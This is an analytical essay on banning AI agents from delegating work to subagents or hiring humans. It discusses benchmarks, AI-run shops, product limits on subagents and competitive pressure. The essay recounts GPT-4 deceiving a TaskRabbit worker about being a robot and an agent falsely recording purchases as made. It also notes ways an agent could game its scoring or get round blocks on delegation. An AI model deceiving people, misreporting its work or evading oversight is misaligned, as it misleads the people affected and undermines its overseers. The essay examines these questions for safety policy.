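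OpenAI disclosed only some of what we would need to determine whether a single agent did the work in the October papers. It published the prompts for ten of the proofs and condensed summaries of the model's attempts at them. It also gave an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation per result, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. They point out that this rules out a swarm of 10,000 agents. It doesn't rule out a small team, because three hours of computation could be one agent working for three hours or 64 agents working for less than three minutes each. The main evidence is therefore OpenAI's statement that a single agent did the work, which is probably true and at least more specific than a statement about prompts.

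The most celebrated result in the release, a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more than three hours. A month earlier, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that 10,000 agents had found a solution that breaks down for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Slashdot's extract, that project cost millions of dollars. OpenAI evidently still devotes more resources to the problems it cares about most.

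Another paper in the release settles whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. It depends on two other new results there. An agent that uses somebody else's theorem hasn't delegated, just as a mathematician who cites a colleague hasn't. The agent would have delegated if it had asked someone else to prove the theorem.

The 372 results are about 9% of the 4,000 problems, so on roughly nine problems in ten the standard procedure produced nothing OpenAI thought worth releasing. A team might have solved many of the others, or hardly any. If OpenAI's account is right, the release does show that an agent working alone isn't limited to easy problems. As in the 950-agent search for enzymes, people divided the work, so a ban on delegation would not have affected the division into 4,000 problems.

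### Software and office work

Closely connected code changes are like the steps of a proof, since each edit limits the next. In CooperBench, pairs of agents at first did much worse than one agent working alone, and barely better than it once they were well organised.

For ordinary faults, the usual test is SWE-bench, which takes real problems from 12 open-source projects and runs tests on the agent's fix. SWE-bench compares models using a deliberately plain agent. The model types a command, sees the output and types another, with no special tools or helpers. Vals AI likewise gives each model only a command line, so that the score reflects the model and not the software around it. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, liked a full run with the plain agent because the scores did not come from the companies selling the models.

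The companies' own scores are higher than any in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* lists a score of 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026. The list doesn't show how many agents worked on each fix, so it is weaker evidence of how well one agent works alone. If one agent did get that score, a team could add at most 11.4 points. With the older models that Kim and colleagues tested, single agents scored nearly the same as the best kind of team.

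Equipment can matter more than the number of agents. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after Epoch upgraded the software around the models, their working environments and their token limits. A researcher who compares a well-equipped team with a badly equipped lone agent will therefore overestimate how much a ban on delegation reduces performance.

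It is harder to judge whether one agent can do longer projects well. Claude Fable 5.1 rebuilt whole programs well on its own but took about twice as long as a team of five, so working alone mostly cost it time. On Du and colleagues' software projects, however, the best team met far more of the requirements than a single agent did. A ban on delegation can therefore make a big project worse as well as slower.

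Work across desktop applications also tends to suit a single agent, because each click depends on what is on the screen. Suppose an agent has to copy figures from an emailed invoice into a spreadsheet and enter the total in an accounting program. Two agents on the same desktop would interfere with each other's control of the mouse. Two agents with separate desktops could process different invoices, but each invoice would be a separate job.

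There is little evidence on how well a single agent handles desktop work. In Kim and colleagues' tests of office tasks such as email and calendars, the best team of agents did only slightly better than a single agent. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, a single agent did about as well as multi-agent systems at planning trips. Both tests only roughly approximate work on a real desktop. An agent that has paid the wrong invoice can't simply try again, so a check before the payment probably helps more than any amount of parallel work.

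### One voice and many ideas

A company's annual report should read as if one person wrote it, and several writers make that harder. Sillano, Arbore and De Russis (2026), in *A Persona-Augmented Multi-Agent System for Varied Narrative Generation*, had agents with different personas write stories. They measured variety by turning each story into a list of numbers and measuring the distance between the lists. Compared with a single model's stories, the best team's were further apart by 0.28 in meaning and 0.18 in style. This variety, though useful in an anthology, would be a drawback in an annual report. The evidence is only indirect, since nobody asked the agents to sound alike. One agent could also adopt each persona in turn if variety were the aim.

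A group might be better at generating ideas than a single agent, because its members can start from different places and prompt new ideas in one another. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using research proposals on 20 topics. In each session, a group of agents discussed a topic for several rounds and then turned the discussion into one proposal. Each kind of group held 50 sessions on every topic.

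Their main measure, the Vendi score, is the effective number of different ideas in a set. Fifty identical proposals score 1, fifty completely unrelated ones score 50, and ten unrelated ideas repeated five times each score 10. Human experts agreed with the score's ranking in 87% of comparisons.

Groups of agents playing early-career researchers with no leader scored 8.08, meaning their 50 proposals had about as much variety as eight unrelated ones. Groups of experts from different fields scored only 4.65, although their wider range of expertise should have increased variety. Groups with a senior leader also produced very similar proposals. When everyone spoke as equals, agents playing senior researchers produced more varied ideas than juniors, so the lack of variety came from combining expertise with hierarchy rather than from seniority alone. The experts' proposals were somewhat better, scoring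 8.50 out of 10 for quality compared with 7.88.

Making the groups bigger hardly helped. Chen and colleagues report that the score per agent fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven. Multiplying by the number of agents gives total scores of about 3.1 and 3.3, so the four extra agents added only about 0.2.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a single model already has plenty of variety and that discussion tends to waste it. An ordinary orchestrator acts as a leader, so it looks like a poor way to organise a search for ideas. A single agent can follow their advice to keep ideas independent by clearing its context after each proposal, so that earlier proposals don't influence later ones. It could also list 50 different directions beforehand and write one proposal for each.

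There is some evidence on the other side. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes VirSci, a simulated community of scientists whose ideas scored 5.24 for novelty, compared with 4.94 for a single-agent system called AI Scientist. But novelty differs from variety, since 50 copies of one startling idea would be novel but not varied. The two systems also differ in design, so the number of agents may not explain the 0.3 gap. The same paper mentions a study that found that language models' ideas cluster in narrow regions whatever the prompt. If that is right, running more copies of one model or clearing one agent's context won't add much variety, but using a different model or asking a person might.

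### Where working alone is weak

An agent working alone takes longer on broad searches, sometimes enormously longer, as with the enzymes, and it may also miss things. On BrowseComp, recent Claude models scored slightly lower alone than in teams, though some of those teams could also use more tokens.

A large batch is different because one agent can handle each item as well as a team could. At 40 files an hour, one agent clears the insurer's backlog of 5,000 files in 125 hours, or a little over five days. A ban on delegation therefore causes no loss if a regulator wants the files within a month. But if the regulator wants them within 24 hours, the agent will finish only 960 and leave 4,040 undone. A developer can calculate this shortfall before starting, so it is the easiest of the losses to predict.

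One agent can usually handle material too big for its context window by reading it in pieces and keeping notes. This is harder when the job requires comparing everything with everything else, such as finding two contracts out of 100 that contradict each other. There are 4,950 pairs, and if contract 12 is no longer in the agent's context when it reaches contract 80, it must rely on its notes. If the notes leave out the clause that matters, the agent will miss the contradiction. A team can fail in the same way, because its orchestrator reads only what the subagents choose to report.

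A lone agent struggles most to check its own work independently. It can clear its context and review the work afresh, but it keeps the blind spots from its training.

The company can get round this without lifting the ban by having a second system or an employee check the files after the agent has finished. The agent hasn't delegated anything, because it didn't choose the checker or hand over any of its task. This is slower than using a reviewer the agent can call on at any moment, but it gives the company a check that the agent doesn't control. It doesn't help with work that requires hands or a professional licence, which the agent can't do at all.

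### Will better models need fewer helpers?

Better models can do more alone. According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, OpenAI first tackled First Proof, a set of ten research problems with unpublished answers, in a "chaotic sprint" with people prompting the model along the way. OpenAI later believed that a simple prompting strategy would be enough for such problems, and by October it was reporting hundreds of results from single agents.

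People also set harder tasks when they have better models. The 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes in the same season that single agents were solving hundreds of lesser problems. On SWE-bench, the scores that Steel.dev lists rose from 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 88.6% for Opus 4.8, and Vals AI has now archived the benchmark.

A more capable model helps with some of the four properties more than others. Larger context windows let one agent handle larger jobs, and faster models can meet deadlines that slower ones would miss. Whether the parts of a job depend on one another is mostly a fact about the job. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but a second check by the same model will still tend to miss the ones that remain.

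So one agent will be able to do more and more jobs well, but those jobs may not become a larger share of what people ask for. For a fixed job such as the 100 contracts, a ban on delegation should be less of a disadvantage every year. For a laboratory competing to solve the hardest current problem, it may always be a serious disadvantage.

The losses below are rough judgements for an agent that runs on a current model, has good tools, can clear its context and has plenty of time unless the task has a deadline.

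| Task | Main evidence | Likely loss from a ban | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long chains of reasoning | Tests with equal budgets, and OpenAI's October papers | None, and perhaps a gain | High, except for the very hardest problems |
| Closely connected changes to code | Pairs of agents did worse than one, or barely better | None or very little | Fairly high |
| Ordinary software faults | Near tie between single agents and teams on SWE-bench | Very little | Medium |
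| Large software projects | Rebuilding whole programs, and Du and colleagues' ten projects | About twice as slow, and sometimes worse | Medium |
| Work across desktop applications | Tests of office tasks and travel planning | Little, unless there are many separate jobs | Low |
| Writing with one voice | Personas made stories more varied in style | None | Low |
| Generating varied ideas | Chen and colleagues' research proposals | Little or none | Medium |
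| Broad searches | BrowseComp and the search for enzymes | Much slower, and slightly worse | High on speed, medium on quality |
| Large batches under a deadline | Arithmetic | Items left undone, though no worse individually | High |
| Material too big for one context window | Clearing old material closed most of the gap on BrowseComp | Slightly worse, or much worse if everything must be compared | Medium |
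| Work that needs an independent check | Cognition's experience with a separate reviewer | Worse, unless people arrange the check themselves | Medium |

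## When does an AI agent need human workers or outside services?

Given enough time and computing power, one AI agent can do most of what a team of agents does. It needs human workers or outside services when a job requires physical action that subagents can't perform either, such as carrying a tray of coffee; when the law requires a person's signature, licence or account; or when only somebody else has the necessary knowledge or access.

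Andon Labs, a safety startup that lets AI agents run real businesses, has met all three needs at a café in Stockholm. Mona, the agent in charge, relies on human baristas. "There's no API for a coffee maker," co-founder Lukas Petersson joked at a business conference (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). An API lets one program operate another.

Legal barriers vary by type of permit. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' report that Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit through an online service that didn't require BankID, Sweden's electronic identification for people. An alcohol licence is harder to get. The City of Malmö requires applicants to be at least 20 and to pass a test on the Alcohol Act. An agent could probably pass the test, but it can't meet the age requirement because it has no date of birth.

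Mona's application included a sketch of the seating, although Mona had never seen the street outside, and the police sent the application back. By the data processing inequality, Mona couldn't have learned anything about the street that was missing from its information by thinking longer, but a barista with a phone could have sent it a photograph.

An AI agent does not always need to hire a person for physical work. Tech Times UK's *Even Robots Can Get Fired* (2026) describes a trial in which six humanoid robots did 1,730 tasks in a Shanghai shop in 24 hours, or about 12 per robot per hour. Two failed their assessments after struggling with cleaning and inventory. An agent that steered such a robot directly would be using a tool, but a robot that ran its own model and decided how to clean the shop would be more like another company's agent.

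### The worker from TaskRabbit

The best-known case of an AI agent hiring somebody comes from tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, which METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (March 2023) discusses. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* records the details. The model couldn't process images, so it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out. Researchers told it to hire a person to open an account with 2Captcha, which solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. They gave it a login for TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and a debit card with $250 on it. One researcher operated the browser, typing and clicking as the model directed.

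The model offered $20, and the worker opened the account in about 15 minutes. When the model tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA. It first planned to delegate the puzzle to another instance of itself, which couldn't have seen it either. The researcher replaced that plan with a hint to ask the worker again.

The worker solved one puzzle and, when a second arrived, asked whether the customer was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then provided the solution, as advertised, but the CAPTCHA expired while the model was leaving a five-star review and a tip and returning to the login page, so it still couldn't use the account.

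The researchers made the decision to hire a human, though people often cite the case as the AI's decision. The need was also temporary, since current models can read images and wouldn't need a worker to see the puzzle. Better models will still need help with tasks that require hands.

### Jobs posted and jobs done

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents could hire people. It advertises more than 787,000 profiles and holds payments until the work is complete. According to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), the agents usually work for a company or developer that could have posted the job instead.

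There seem to be far more willing workers than jobs. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found 303 listings on the platform on 20 February. The homepage gave the number of listings as 12,049, which was also the total number of workers the 303 listings asked for. Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of these showed no places filled. One of the researchers applied for a job, followed an Instagram page as instructed and submitted a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. *Rent-a-Human* (Landes) describes a $40 parcel collection that attracted 30 applicants but was never done.

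It is also hard to tell which requesters are agents. Of the 303 listings, 99 came through software channels instead of the website. People can use those channels too, and the platform labelled all 99 requesters as human. An account called Clawdia posted an urgent delivery job through the channel built for agents. Mehta and Deshkumar couldn't rule out that a person was behind it, and they don't report who authorised the job or whether anyone delivered the item.

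By 31 May the market had grown, and YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, counted 779 task listings, 404 of which the requesters had cancelled. Only 72 of the 779 had an agent or bot label, and these were posted under 20 displayed names. Of the 72, 75% involved physical action, compared with 45% of the listings with a human label. We would expect this difference if agents mostly hire people for physical work, but 30 of the 72 were for research fieldwork, and YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis. Even if an agent did post a listing, that shows only that it advertised the work. Two smaller markets had one listing in total.

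### Shops with an agent in charge

Andon Labs' first shop, Andon Market in San Francisco, was in the news by April 2026. Stan (2026) recounts in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the company put an agent called Luna in charge of opening a profitable shop, with a budget of $100,000, a payment card and an internet connection. Luna chose the stock, commissioned a muralist and hired staff.

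Luna relied on people for legal standing. According to Moneywise, Andon Labs' founders signed the three-year lease, and the company's operations team still approves significant purchases. Luna advertised on Indeed, interviewed candidates with its camera off and hired two workers, but Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) reports that system errors also led Luna to try to hire somebody in Afghanistan.

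People at Andon Labs dismissed a worker after reviewing a recommendation from Luna, although news outlets ran headlines in August saying that Luna had fired the worker. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Luna recommended dismissal after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit.

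Mona did more of the setup for a café in Stockholm in spring 2026. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove.

Both agents got people to work for them, but neither has built a good business. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report of no customers at Andon Market. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days it takes in no more than Mona's tokens cost.

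### Is buying a service delegation?

Agents need fewer and fewer intermediaries. In 2023 a researcher had to type and click for GPT-4. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, operates ordinary software directly, and Mona submitted its permit application online. An agent like this doesn't need a clerk to copy figures between programs or a travel agent to book a train. If it has a payment card, it doesn't need someone to make purchases for it. A ban on delegation therefore rules out less computer work than it used to, but the agent still needs people to drive the train or cook lunch.

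Under the test of discretion, a purchase is delegation if the seller decides anything that the person who set the task would care about, and direct action otherwise. Mona's electricity contract is direct action, because the supplier delivers standard power and nobody at the café cares how. Hiring a painter for Luna's mural is delegation, because a painter usually decides a good deal about what customers will see.

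A purchase can have a fixed price and still be delegation. A translation agency might charge by the word and take orders online, so an agent could have all 100 contracts translated with one click. If every purchase counted as direct action, the agent could obey the ban while paying others to do all the translation, which the ban was supposed to prevent. But counting every purchase as delegation would stop the agent from buying even a stamp.

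An agent can also turn some delegation into direct action by making more decisions itself. If it asks a caterer for "a nice lunch", the caterer plans the meal, but if it orders 40 cheese sandwiches from a menu, the caterer has little left to decide unless an ingredient runs out.

### A conference for 40 people

Lichtenberg describes a small test of this kind of work. Before a Fortune conference in June 2026, about 25 of the magazine's staff sent requests to Vendo, an Andon Labs agent assigned to buy items for the guests. Vendo could buy things without an intermediary, but it couldn't manage dozens of requests. It lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the conference. The items arrived just in time.

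Suppose a research institute in Malmö asks an agent to arrange a one-day conference with an outside speaker, lunch and wine. The agent has email, a browser and a payment card. A ban based on the strict definition of delegation rules out every supplier with staff, because people adapt. Outside suppliers differ in how much discretion they have, but they nearly always meet the other conditions of the loose definition, so whether a loose ban rules out a supplier depends on how much that supplier decides.

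| Step | What it needs | Strict ban | Loose ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the programme and budget | The agent | Done | Done |
| Invite guests and track replies | The agent | Done | Done |
| Book a furnished room | A purchase | Undone | Done |
| Order lunch from a set menu | A purchase | Undone | Done |
| Print badges to the agent's design | A purchase | Undone | Done |
| Serve wine from a fixed list | A purchase from a licensed restaurant | Undone | Done |
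| Sign the liability agreement | A person at the institute | Undone | Undone |
| Give the main talk | The speaker | Undone | Undone |
| Greet guests and fix the microphone | A person in the room | Undone | Undone |
| Photograph the day | A photographer | Undone | Undone |

Under the strict ban, the agent leaves eight of the ten steps undone, and the conference has no venue. Under the loose ban, it leaves four undone, so the guests get lunch and wine but the conference has no speakers.

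As in the wine example, an agent can sometimes get around a legal barrier by buying a service. It can't hold a licence, but it can choose a restaurant that has one. It can't buy the signature this way if the agreement has to bind the institute. Somebody at the institute must agree to it, with or without the ban on delegation.

Whether inviting a speaker counts as delegation depends on how the agent's task is defined. If the task includes the talk, inviting a speaker is delegation, and no agent under either ban could arrange a conference. The institute could define the task as arranging the event and treat the talk as the speaker's independent work, but it would have to write this into the rule.

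### Handing steps back to the user

The agent could instead give the institute the steps it can't do, and the institute would then engage the helpers. The agent could still compare rooms, draft the lunch order and list three photographers with their prices, but an employee would choose, sign and pay.

This preserves most of the safety benefit of the ban. The agent employs nobody and controls no money, and each supplier answers to the institute, which can cancel an order without going through the agent. Andon Labs already keeps some of these powers by employing the staff and approving large purchases. Willison wants people to approve anything such agents do that affects outsiders. When Mona made mistakes, it often sent several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to suppliers, who hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment.

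The main drawback of both bans is the time they take. If each returned step takes an employee 15 minutes, the strict ban adds two hours of work for the institute and the loose ban adds one. Waiting adds further delay if the employee handles the agent's requests only once a day. Under the strict ban, the employee has to deal with the room first, then the lunch, wine and helpers, and finally the badges once everyone has confirmed, which takes three days. Under the loose ban, the agent can book the room itself and send the other four steps in one list, which takes one day.

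A three-day wait hardly matters if the conference is three months away, but it would if the conference were on Friday. Some steps can't wait even an hour. GPT-4's second CAPTCHA expired while a person was involved. A broken microphone needs someone in the room to fix it, so the institute should arrange for a technician beforehand.

Approval can also become a formality. If the employee pays for whatever the agent suggests, an agent with an outcome objective can get as many people hired as it likes by asking. A doing-it-yourself objective removes the incentive to do this. But if that objective covers the whole conference, the agent can never succeed, since it can't do every step itself. The institute would have to score the agent only on a list of its own steps, such as the programme, the invitations and the draft orders. The institute should fix that list in advance, or the agent could improve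 its score by handing back anything difficult.

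## Have limits on delegation lasted in real products?

Companies that sell coding agents have tried milder rules than a ban on delegation, and few of those rules have lasted unchanged. Anthropic and OpenAI revised many of their limits within months, sometimes within days, though not always to allow more delegation. Both companies still let customers turn subagents off and make subagents work under permissions that come from the agent above them.

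The limits mostly cap three things: nesting depth (how many layers of subagents can exist below the main agent), how many subagents can run at once, and how many a session can start in total. With a depth limit of one, the main agent can start subagents, but they can't start any of their own.

### Claude Code: one layer, five, one, three

Until June 2026, subagents in Claude Code couldn't start other subagents. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents* quotes Anthropic's documentation from the time, which explained that this prevented infinite nesting. The rule didn't keep the number of agents small. In May, while the rule was still in force, Anthropic introduced dynamic workflows, in which Claude runs tens to hundreds of agents in the background.

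The table shows what happened next. The dates come from the release notes that Anthropic (2026) publishes for Claude Code.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Subagents can start subagents, up to five layers deep | To manage context, with a cap to prevent "runaway concurrent trees" |
| 17 July | At most 200 subagents per session | To stop runaway delegation loops |
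| 21 July | At most 20 subagents at once by default | To stop one message from starting an unlimited number |
| 21 July | Nesting off by default | None |
| 24 July | Three layers by default | None |
| 7 August | No limit on the total per session | So that long sessions stop refusing new subagents |

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, announced the June change on X and described it as "agents kicking off agents as a way to better manage context". A subagent with a messy job, such as searching server logs, could now pass that job to its own subagent and keep only the result. Cherny called five layers a starting point and asked users what they thought.

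At first the limit didn't fully work. Release notes that Matins (2026) reposted on 18 June list a fix for foreground subagents, those that an agent waits for, which had been starting endless chains of further subagents. So for about a week, the limit of five probably held only for background subagents. In July, Anthropic also made subagents less likely to pass their entire task to another subagent, a practice that adds cost without dividing the work.

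If every agent starts five subagents, three layers produce 155 subagents in total and five layers produce 3,905. At $2 per subagent, five layers would cost $7,810.

The cap of 200 subagents would have stopped that tree early. Anthropic introduced it in the same release as a cap of 200 web searches per session, meant to stop runaway search loops. The company seems to have seen subagents as another thing an agent stuck in a loop could waste.

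But a cap on the total also blocks legitimate users. Suppose the translation company keeps one session open and starts ten subagents every working day. It reaches the cap of 200 after four weeks, although no more than ten ever run at once. A user could reset the count by clearing the conversation, but would lose the accumulated context. Anthropic dropped the cap after three weeks but kept the limits on depth and on simultaneous subagents (Anthropic, 2026).

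The limit of 20 subagents at once is better suited to preventing runaway growth. If five subagents each try to start five more, the first 15 will start and Claude Code will block the other ten until some of the 20 have finished. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026), Claude then does the work itself or asks the user to raise the limit. When Claude does the work itself, the limit acts as a small, temporary ban on delegation, but a user who is asked to raise it may simply do so.

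Anthropic exempts sessions that use ultracode, a high-effort setting, from the limit of 20 subagents, and lets Claude resume a finished subagent even if that exceeds the limit. Dynamic workflows have their own limits. Since 24 July, Claude has by default aimed to use fewer than 15 agents in a workflow, but the software doesn't enforce this guideline.

The July changes to nesting are the hardest to explain. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) labelled the removal of nesting a breaking change, one that can stop customers' existing set-ups from working. Three days later, Anthropic restored nesting to three layers in the same release that added its new model, Claude Opus 5. It may have done so because Opus 5 delegated more sensibly than earlier models, or because customers complained.

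The default depth went from one to five, back to one, and then up to three in just over six weeks. It is now stricter than the five layers allowed in June, but customers can change it, whereas Claude Fast found no setting for doing so in June.

### Codex and OpenClaw

OpenAI made depth adjustable in Codex before Anthropic did in Claude Code, and chose a cautious default. In June 2026, OpenAI described subagents as on by default in "current" releases, which suggests they were off in some earlier ones. Even then, Codex started them only when the user explicitly asked. The default depth was one, and at most six agent threads (each the running conversation of one agent) could be open at once.

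OpenAI advised customers to keep that depth unless they specifically needed deeper nesting. With more layers, a broad instruction to delegate could make each layer start another, using more tokens, time and computing resources on the customer's machine. OpenAI added that the limit on threads didn't remove this risk. A limit of six threads at a time still allows a very long series of subagents.

By September, OpenAI had relaxed the requirement for an explicit request, and Codex can now delegate if the user asks or the project's instructions call for it. These instructions can be in a skill or in AGENTS.md, a text file containing instructions for agents that work on the project. One programmer can write "use subagents for reviews" once, and Codex can follow it for everyone who works on the project. A human still gave permission, but that person may have left the company by the time Codex uses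 it.

OpenAI has loosened the limit further in ChatGPT Work, which runs agents on OpenAI's servers. At most effort levels, the user must still ask for delegation. At the highest level, Ultra, ChatGPT can delegate without being asked when parallel agents would significantly improve speed or quality. Ultra is available only to eligible accounts and on some models, so OpenAI has removed the requirement for the users who are probably most willing to pay for extra agents.

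OpenAI also replaced the thread setting with one that limits how many subagent threads can be open at once in a session, not counting the main agent. The old name still works, but OpenAI no longer gives a default number. The list of settings no longer includes a maximum depth, so customers have lost a documented way to limit nesting, though Codex may still have a fixed limit built in.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. *Sub-Agents* records a change that let its subagents start their own subagents. To reduce wasted tokens, the same change made permission to do so depend on a subagent's depth in the chain of delegation. This limit made it practical to allow more delegation than before.

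Moonshot has been less restrained, and advertises its swarm's 300 subagents as a strength.

### Agents that wait to be asked

Anthropic also tried to make Claude delegate less by changing its instructions. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026) reports that from 19 July, Claude was told not to start subagents unless the user asked for them or named a particular kind. A request to be "thorough" was no longer enough. Claude was also told to do small tasks itself and not to start a subagent just to double-check work that fitted in the main conversation. According to Anthropic's own notes for the same day, Claude would also stop running its code review and verification routines without being asked.

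In the summer of 2026, the makers of two leading coding agents both set them to work alone on ordinary tasks unless someone asked for more. This default fits the evidence that a single agent does well on closely connected code. It doesn't show that customers preferred it, because the companies had their own reasons for choosing it. Subagents' requests count towards the same usage limits as the main conversation, so a subscriber whose agent delegates freely reaches those limits sooner and may blame the company.

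Claude Fast puts early reactions to nesting at roughly 64% positive and 35% negative. Critics worried about cost, usage limits and how well an agent four or five layers down would understand the original request. Those worries are sensible, but the percentages are weak evidence because Claude Fast gives no sample or method and sells a kit for running teams of Claude agents. It also found that Claude often had to be told to use nesting, so allowing nesting may have changed less in practice than the release notes suggest.

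### What cost limits can tell us about safety rules

Anthropic and OpenAI said these limits were meant to prevent infinite nesting and runaway loops, and to reduce token use, delay and the strain on customers' computers. OpenAI also mentioned predictability, which is the reason closest to a safety concern. Neither company presented the limits as a way to stop an AI system from extending its reach, which is the purpose of a doing-it-yourself objective.

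This makes their history weak evidence about how long a safety rule would last. A company has good reason to relax a cost limit when agents become cheaper or delegate better. But if it had limited delegation because a capable system could do more harm with a thousand helpers, a more capable model would be a reason to keep or tighten the limit. Anthropic relaxed its limit on the day it released a more capable model, which makes sense for a cost limit but would be worrying for a safety limit.

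A customer who allows 3,905 subagents pays for them, so it is reasonable to let them choose the depth. But if the danger is to other people, a limit that the customer can lift by changing one number gives those people very little protection.

For the same reason, a limit on the number of subagents may soon be unnecessary for controlling costs. Anthropic's *Week 30 · July 20–24, 2026* (2026) announced that the spending cap a customer can set for a Claude Code run now covers subagents. Once spending reaches the cap, Claude can't start more subagents, and those running in the background stop. A customer with a $50 cap doesn't need to care whether the money goes on three subagents or thirty. The number would still matter to someone worried about how many places Claude can act in, because even cheap subagents can each act in a different place.

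The episode shows how easily a developer can change a limit in software. Anthropic reversed its default on nesting in three days, and anyone who installed the update got the new default without choosing it. A safety rule set in software would need some protection against changes by its own developer, such as a public commitment or an outside check.

Anthropic's security rules are a better comparison, and the company mostly tightened them over the same months. In auto mode, a separate program called a classifier decides whether Claude may take a risky action, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. In June, Anthropic made the classifier check each subagent before it starts, because subagents could previously request blocked actions without review. In August, the company extended the check to messages that Claude sends to other agent sessions.

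Anthropic added checks on delegation, but it also loosened human supervision and gave more of the checking to software. On 14 August, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or organisation had already chosen another default. In November, it raised the number of messages a session in its desktop app can send to the user's other sessions before it has to wait for the user to type something, from 10 to 20.

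### What customers can still forbid

An administrator can still deny Claude Code the Agent tool, which stops Claude from delegating to any subagent. Since June, Claude has also used that tool to start teammates in its experimental agent teams, so the same rule should stop those too. A customer can also set narrower rules, such as blocking one kind of subagent, blocking subagents that run on an expensive model, or setting the delegation depth to one. Codex has a single setting that turns off its multi-agent tools.

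Inherited permissions have also lasted. In Codex, subagents get the parent's sandbox, the set of restrictions on which files and networks an agent can reach. Codex reapplies the user's current choices whenever it starts a subagent, even if that subagent's own file has different defaults. In Claude Code, a subagent can skip permission prompts only if the main conversation does.

Inheritance stops a subagent from having more freedom than its parent, but the parent's own permissions may be unsafe. If a user has turned approvals off in Codex, every subagent also works without them. Permissions can also spread from a subagent to its parent. When a background subagent in Claude Code asks to run a kind of command and the user allows it for the rest of the session, the grant also covers the main conversation and all other subagents, even if the user meant to trust only that one.

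Denying the Agent tool does not fully ban delegation. Dynamic workflows use a separate tool. Claude Code sessions on the same computer have been able to message one another since August, so one session could ask another to do part of its work. Claude can also run a command that starts a new Claude Code session. An administrator could block that command by name, but an agent that can write and run its own scripts has many other ways to start a program.

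## Could a ban on delegation survive competition?

Anthropic and OpenAI could relax many of their limits on subagents without much regret, because the limits were there mainly to control costs. A developer that bans delegation for safety faces a harder choice when a competitor sells agents that share out the work. It will keep the ban only while:

Lost revenue + lost capability < expected harm, liability and loss of trust that the ban avoids

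Only costs that fall on the developer are sure to affect its decision. Suppose a developer earns $500 million a year, and the ban cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 3% to 1%. An accident would cost the developer $1 billion in damages and lost trust, so the ban saves it an average of 2% of $1 billion, or $20 million, a year. The accident would also cost other people $9 billion that the developer never has to pay. These numbers are invented, as are those in the table, which compares a small performance gap between single agents and teams with a large one.

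| Yearly amount | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost to competitors | $10 million | $150 million |
| Cost of catching up with competitors' research | $2 million | $30 million |
| Total cost of the ban | $12 million | $180 million |
| Accident costs the developer avoids | $20 million | $20 million |
| What it does | Keeps the ban | Lifts the ban |
| Costs it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm | $200 million | $200 million |
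| What it would then do | Keeps the ban | Keeps the ban |

The ban survives without legal support if the gap is small, but if the gap is large, it survives only if the developer has to pay for the harm to other people or cares about that harm regardless.

### The pressure to lift it

The lost revenue also depends on what competitors do. Suppose there are only two developers, the gap is large, and both start with a ban. While both keep it, customers can't switch to a developer without one. Each developer loses perhaps $5 million from people who buy less, and avoids $20 million in accident costs. The next table shows how much better or worse off one developer is each year than if neither had a ban.

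| | Rival keeps its ban | Rival lifts its ban |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps its ban | Gains $15 million | Loses $160 million |
| Developer lifts its ban | Gains $150 million | No change |

Lifting the ban pays better whatever the rival does, although both developers would rather both keep it than both lift it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models a harsher contest, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. More teams and more hostility between them can make a disaster more likely. Better information about one another's capabilities can too, because a team that knows it is slightly behind knows what it would gain by taking fewer precautions. The market for agents is less extreme, since the second-best developer still has customers. A ban on delegation there would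 probably weaken over several product releases.

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AIs that act (agents) will displace AIs that only give advice (tools). The economic reason is that human checks limit a tool's speed. By Amdahl's law, if a person's checks take up half the time a decision needs, even a perfect AI can at most double the speed. Gwern also argues that agents should learn and reason better, because choosing what to look at, how long to compute and which data to gather are all actions. An agent can refrain from acting, so once it has learned when to refrain, it should never do worse than a tool.

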